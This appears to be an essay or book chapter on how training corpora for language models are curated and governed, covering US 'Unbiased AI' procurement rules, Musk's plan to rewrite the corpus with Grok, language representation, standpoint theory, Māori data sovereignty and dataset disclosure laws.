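Neutrality is a different standard from accuracy, and the two can conflict. If one party to a dispute is right about the facts, an accurate account will favour it. When people disagree about values, as they do over abortion, facts alone won't settle the matter, and neutrality means giving each side a fair hearing. Wikipedia combines the two standards in its policy of presenting significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. Most of the difficulty is then in deciding which sources are reliable.

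A corpus also differs from an encyclopaedia because it has many authors. It could be balanced even if every document in it were partisan, and a filter that kept only neutral documents would remove every sermon, manifesto and angry letter. Neutrality would have to be a property of the whole mixture, and there is no agreed way to choose the right mixture, since giving each side of every question equal space would give flat-earthers as much as geographers.

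Curators can at least test whether a filter treats matched documents alike. They could take 1,000 political posts, swap the parties' names and see how often the filter changes its decision. A filter that passed would be neutral in one useful sense, but it could still remove more posts from one party's supporters if they swear more.

### The American rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed the *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), which lets US federal agencies buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan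 judgements in a model's outputs unless users ask for those judgements or can readily see them.

One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. People of any politics can object to that, because it gets history wrong. But the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI builds into AI. Researchers test and argue about whether unconscious bias affects hiring, so a developer who removed their papers would be giving up truth-seeking for the sake of neutrality. In an article, Brookings, a Washington think tank, asks what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice.

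The order doesn't mention how training data is selected, and all its examples concern how finished models behaved. The guidance for carrying it out, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires agencies to ask sellers for "model, system, and/or data cards", the summaries that developers publish about their products. A seller can therefore comply with a system card and no data card. Agencies may also ask what a developer did during pre-training to affect accuracy, but they don't have to. Agencies that build their own models face a stricter standard, because they are expected to document the pre-training.

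In June 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, proposed a stricter clause. According to the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the draft no longer mentioned DEI, but it barred contractors from embedding partisan judgements through "training data selection". The clause would therefore have applied directly to the choice of training data. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of the draft, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

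The final clause took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements and instead requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" a model to be accurate and objective. The government may test the model's answers for "unsolicited ideological content" and stop using it at any time. On October 20, the Pentagon issued its own guidance with sample contract language and told its buyers that they must comply with the White House's directives, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

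| Date | Rule | What it requires on training data |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Executive order | Nothing specific |
| December 2025 | Office of Management and Budget guidance | Agencies must request summary cards and may ask about pre-training |
| June 2026 | GSA draft | No embedding of partisan judgements through data selection |
| October 2026 | GSA final clause | Reasonable efforts to "train" for accuracy |

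The word "train" could cover the choice of data, but a developer could probably satisfy the clause through post-training alone. A company could delete every left-wing or every right-wing newspaper from its corpus and still pass if the model's answers seemed balanced to the government's testers. The tests may not be demanding. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, criticises the December guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

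### Musk's plan to rewrite the corpus

In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that Grok, his company xAI's model, would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain it on the result, according to The Decoder. He later explained on a podcast that Grok would take a page, such as a Wikipedia article, decide what was true, half true, false or missing, and write a corrected version (TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*).

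Maini and colleagues made models safer by rewriting harmful documents, and a careful model could correct many dates and sums in a training corpus. Whether this reduces errors overall depends on how often the model also makes true claims false. Suppose a corpus contains a million factual claims, 3 per cent of them false, and the model corrects 80 per cent of the false ones. If it also makes 1 per cent of the true claims false, errors fall from 30,000 to 15,700. If it makes 3 per cent of them false, errors rise to 35,100. The break-even point is about 2.5 per cent, so a model that edits a mostly accurate corpus must very rarely introduce errors.

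Rewriting also makes errors harder to find. When two pages give different dates for the same event, a reader knows that at least one is wrong. If Grok rewrites both pages to give the same wrong date, a model's training data no longer contains that sign of an error. Keeping the original beside each rewrite would help, much as Rawson and Muñoz left the library's menus unchanged and built an index.

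It also matters who controls the editor. In February 2025 an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions to make it ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. The Decoder reports that xAI confirmed the change and called it unauthorised.

The nearest thing to a public trial is Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by Grok that xAI launched in October 2025. People can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. By February 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). DiResta and Robertson (2026) later found that no article appeared to have changed since April 24, and The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating* reports that they counted 13,002 suggestions stuck in review, on a site with six million articles. Updates resumed in late September, according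 to Monakhova, a reporter for the Russian business site RB.RU.

In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) nevertheless credits Grokipedia with finding obscure details that Wikipedia could use. This suggests that such a model could play a more modest role, proposing additions for someone else to check. Readers can't tell from Grokipedia's articles whether xAI has retrained Grok on a rewritten corpus, so the central part of Musk's plan remains untested in public.

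### Representing people in proportion

If no editor can be trusted to be impartial, a curator might give everyone equal weight. More than a billion people use AI, and it seems unfair for someone's language or way of life to matter less because their country got broadband later. Proportional representation also gives curators a measurable target. For example, English's share of Common Crawl would have to fall by more than half.

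But the right proportions depend on which population the developer counts. Romansh is the main language of about 40,000 people, roughly 0.5 per cent of Switzerland's population. In a corpus of 13.7 trillion tokens, the size of Beam's distinct data, a share based on the world's population would be about 67 million tokens. A share based on Switzerland's would be about 68 billion, which is almost certainly more than all the Romansh ever written. A developer could also count a model's likely users, which would favour people who are already online, or include past generations, who wrote a good part of any historical collection.

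Matching the text to any of these populations is even harder. Tagalog speakers are about 1 per cent of the world's population, but Tagalog is only about 0.01 per cent of Common Crawl, so a curator who started from Common Crawl would have to repeat each Tagalog page about a hundred times. The model would memorise those pages without learning much more about the Philippines. Czech's share of Common Crawl is about ten times Czech speakers' share of the population, so the curator would have to delete nine-tenths of the Czech text, which would hurt Czechs without helping Filipinos.

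A minimum amount of text for each community would make more sense than a proportional share. To answer a Romansh speaker's questions well, a model needs enough text in Romansh and enough about the places where people speak it, whatever share of the corpus that is. Developers could find out how much is enough by testing models with people from each community. Someone would still have to decide which communities get their own test, because people can be grouped in too many ways to test every group.

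Opinions are harder to represent proportionally than languages. If a tenth of a country believes vaccines cause autism, proportional representation would seem to give that belief a tenth of the text about vaccines. Most curators would resist this, because they worry that including a claim helps to spread it.

### Including a view and endorsing it

A library can hold *Mein Kampf* without recommending it. In 2016 a Munich research institute published an edition with about 3,500 scholarly notes, giving historians the text along with corrections to its claims. Including a view in a corpus likewise doesn't endorse it, and a curator who removed everything objectionable would leave a model without information about much of the twentieth century.

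The comparison has limits, because readers of a library book know which book they are reading, while a model's answers blend material from millions of documents. When Waight and colleagues trained a model on the Chinese state's articles, its answers became more favourable to the government, even though the researchers didn't mean to endorse the articles. So including material can have some of the effects of endorsing it, at least when a model is trained on it in concentrated form.

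Curators have some control over this. One copy of a manifesto, presented with its author, date and historians' accounts of what followed, should teach a model something quite different from a thousand anonymous copies. Maini and colleagues' markers for unsafe text are a crude way of adding such context. Post-training can also teach a model to report what a group believes without endorsing it. So for most opinions, the useful questions are how often the view appears and what surrounds it. Removal makes more sense for a working nerve gas recipe, which is dangerous regardless of anyone's beliefs.

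### Standpoint theory

The remaining position accepts that every curator selects data from a particular point of view. It draws on standpoint theory, which feminist philosophers and sociologists developed from the 1970s. According to the theory, what people can easily notice depends partly on their place in society, and people with less power sometimes notice things that others miss. The sociologist Dorothy Smith pointed out that dividing life into "work" and "leisure" suits a man with an office job much better than a woman who looks after children at home. Researchers who had never looked after children at home had less reason to see a problem with this division.

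Sandra Harding argued in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) that research should therefore start from the lives of marginalised people. She wanted a stronger kind of objectivity, in which researchers examine their own assumptions as critically as their evidence. For a corpus, that would mean auditing the people who chose the word list as well as the pages it removed, and asking the nurse what is wrong with the filter before asking its designer.

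In *Situated Knowledges* (1988), Donna Haraway attacked what she called the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. She thought relativism was the same trick, since someone who treats all views as equally good also avoids answering for any particular one. She also warned against romanticising the views of the oppressed. In her account, people always see from a particular position and can be held responsible for what they claim to see.

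Critics have raised several objections. In 1993, Louise Antony described a "bias paradox": if every view is partial, it isn't clear what is wrong with the bias of powerful men. Cassandra Pinnick argued that nobody had produced evidence that marginalised researchers do better science. Helen Longino asked which standpoint should prevail when, for instance, women disagree with one another. She treated objectivity as a property of communities, and argued that a community is more objective when people with different assumptions can criticise one another and actually change their minds.

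In *Why Standpoint Matters* (2003), Alison Wylie replies that belonging to a group doesn't automatically make someone right, and that whether their experience helps depends on the question. That makes standpoint theory testable, and Deas and colleagues' audit gives it some support. The native speakers in the audit knew the dialect well enough to expose errors in a dialect tool that earlier researchers had missed. They still disagreed with one another about which texts were harmful, so their experience didn't give them a shared opinion about what a model should learn.

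For corpora, the theory suggests that there should be many curators and that each should state a point of view. A Catholic university, a trade union and a Kenyan publisher could each assemble a collection, and developers could compare the resulting models. This would make visible the choices that are now hidden as defaults, and no single mistake would affect every model.

Assembling a collection is fairly cheap, but it has little effect unless someone trains a good model on it, and few organisations can afford to. A second difficulty is that Musk could describe his rewritten corpus as just another openly declared standpoint. The Chinese standard-setters could make the same claim, since they publish what political content they want removed, but they don't allow the companies they regulate to choose differently. Declaring a point of view is therefore not enough. Longino's conditions are more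 useful because they require that outsiders can inspect a curator's choices and have some prospect of changing them.

### Being represented and refusing to be collected

Some people don't want to be in the corpus, though critics of filters usually assume that people do. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to record themselves reading phrases in te reo Māori, the Māori language. About 2,500 people supplied more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software, and declined to give them to outside companies or put them on an open platform. Its licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and is meant to ensure that the benefits return to Māori.

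The policy let Te Hiku decide who used the recordings and for what. Te Hiku also had to give up outside offers and build the software itself, with help from a government grant of about NZ$13 million over seven years. The policy couldn't protect material that was already online. OpenAI trained its speech model Whisper on 1,381 hours of Māori audio, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in the competition. Staff at Te Hiku criticised this in 2023 as another form of colonisation.

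A language community that stays out of datasets may get worse tools or have to use English, but if it joins in, outsiders may sell its language back to it. Refusal works best for material the community still holds, such as recordings and archives, and hardly at all for public web pages. A community can also allow some uses and refuse others, as Te Hiku does, which is often better than making its data entirely open or closed.

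It is harder to say who may refuse. Te Hiku belongs to several *iwi*, or tribes, of the far north, so it has some authority over recordings that people there made for it. But it can't speak for every Māori person, and some would no doubt like every chatbot to speak their language fluently. In 2020 the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò accepted that experience shapes what people know but criticised deferring to whichever member of a group happens to be present. Those present are often better educated and better connected than the rest of the group. A developer who consults three professors about a dialect may have this problem without noticing.

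One way to limit the problem is to separate text by a community from text about it. People who recorded their grandparents' stories have a good claim to decide who uses them, but a much weaker claim over a journalist's article about their town. If communities could veto any text about them, a church could remove reporting about abuse by its priests. It could also remove a survivor's account that appeared on a charity's website, even though she belongs to the parish. For text about them, communities should have a chance to add, correct and object, but not to delete.

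### Volunteers and public institutions

The BigScience project, which involved more than a thousand researchers, is the largest attempt so far to have many people deliberately choose what goes into a corpus. Its ROOTS corpus, finished in 2022, contains 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Participants chose and documented the sources of about 62 per cent of it. The rest came from OSCAR, a filtered version of Common Crawl, and fluent speakers helped set the filters for their own languages.

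This gave several African and Indian languages more attention than they usually get. But the choice of languages depended partly on who volunteered, and the 46 chosen still left out German, Japanese and Russian. BLOOM, the model trained on ROOTS, used a French public supercomputer and a grant of computing time worth about €3 million. It did worse on the HELM tests than OPT, a Meta model of about the same size. Those tests are mostly in English, which made up only about 30 per cent of ROOTS, so the results don't show that choosing sources by hand made the data worse.

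Switzerland's Apertus has a different basis for its authority. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released the first version in 2025 and published the training data and methods. They checked which websites had opted out of AI crawling by early 2025 and removed those sites' pages from older crawls too. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages. They also wrote a charter, based on Swiss values such as neutrality and consensus, to guide the assistant's answers on contested topics. The charter is an unusually open statement of a standpoint, but it does not guide the selection of the corpus.

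Apertus shows that a public body can respect refusals and disclose what it does, and that the drawbacks are tolerable. The corpus still isn't under democratic control, because researchers rather than Swiss voters made the choices. The developers also reuse some datasets that others had already filtered, so even a publicly funded project inherits earlier curators' judgement.

Ordinary people could have more say in what goes into a dataset. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. That model showed less social bias than a comparable model trained on Anthropic's own principles and performed about as well. The experiment concerned post-training, but a similar panel could decide how many harmless pages are worth losing to remove one harmful page, or issue rulings on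 a few hundred hard cases for curators to follow, even though it couldn't read 97 billion documents. Someone would still have to choose which population to draw the panel from, and an American panel would have no better claim to decide for Kenya than a company does.

### Disclosure

If people can't agree on who should decide what goes into a dataset, developers can still disclose what they decided. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions, as electronic components come with a sheet of specifications. Datasheets are voluntary, but curators who complete one explain, among other things, how they cleaned the data, whether they kept the raw data, and whether others can use the same cleaning software. Keeping the raw data matters most, because outsiders can't check what a filter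 removed if nobody saved it.

Two laws now require some disclosure. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish the training summaries that the AI Accountability Lab graded. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a summary of their datasets. The summary covers the data's sources, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

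| | What it asks about cleaning or removal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | What the curators did, whether they kept the raw data, and whether the software is available | None |
| EU summary | A general description of measures to avoid or remove illegal content | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AB 2013 | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose | None in the law itself |

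Neither law requires developers to disclose a filter's threshold, its error rate or how much it removed. The European requirement on removal covers only illegal content, so a developer can describe how it blocks abuse images and leave out the filters that delete legal pages for being rude or badly written. Under the Californian law, "we filtered the data to improve quality and safety" might well be enough. If a filter deleted the nurse's leaflet, the developer would not have to include anything in either summary that would suggest this to her.

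Enforcement is at an early stage. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The 46 models for which the AI Accountability Lab could find no summary are an obvious place to start. In California, AB 2013 requires developers to describe their training data in outline. xAI, which plans to rewrite human knowledge, sued in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, but that decision didn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

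The trade-secret argument has some force, since a detailed recipe for a good corpus is valuable. It is weaker for harm filters, because competitors would gain little from learning how many pages a developer removed as sexual, or how often it was wrong. A developer could publish those figures for each filter along with a random sample of the removed pages, withholding anything illegal, private or dangerous. US federal procurement rules now give developers a small incentive to disclose more. Under the GSA's final AI contract clause, contractors need not pass on certain foreign-control requirements to suppliers of a "Fully Open Model". The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) defines this as a model whose training datasets, among other things, are open to public inspection.

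Even full disclosure helps only if somebody acts on it. C4's word list has always been public, and Dodge and colleagues published their audit of its effects in 2021, but developers were still using the list in 2026.
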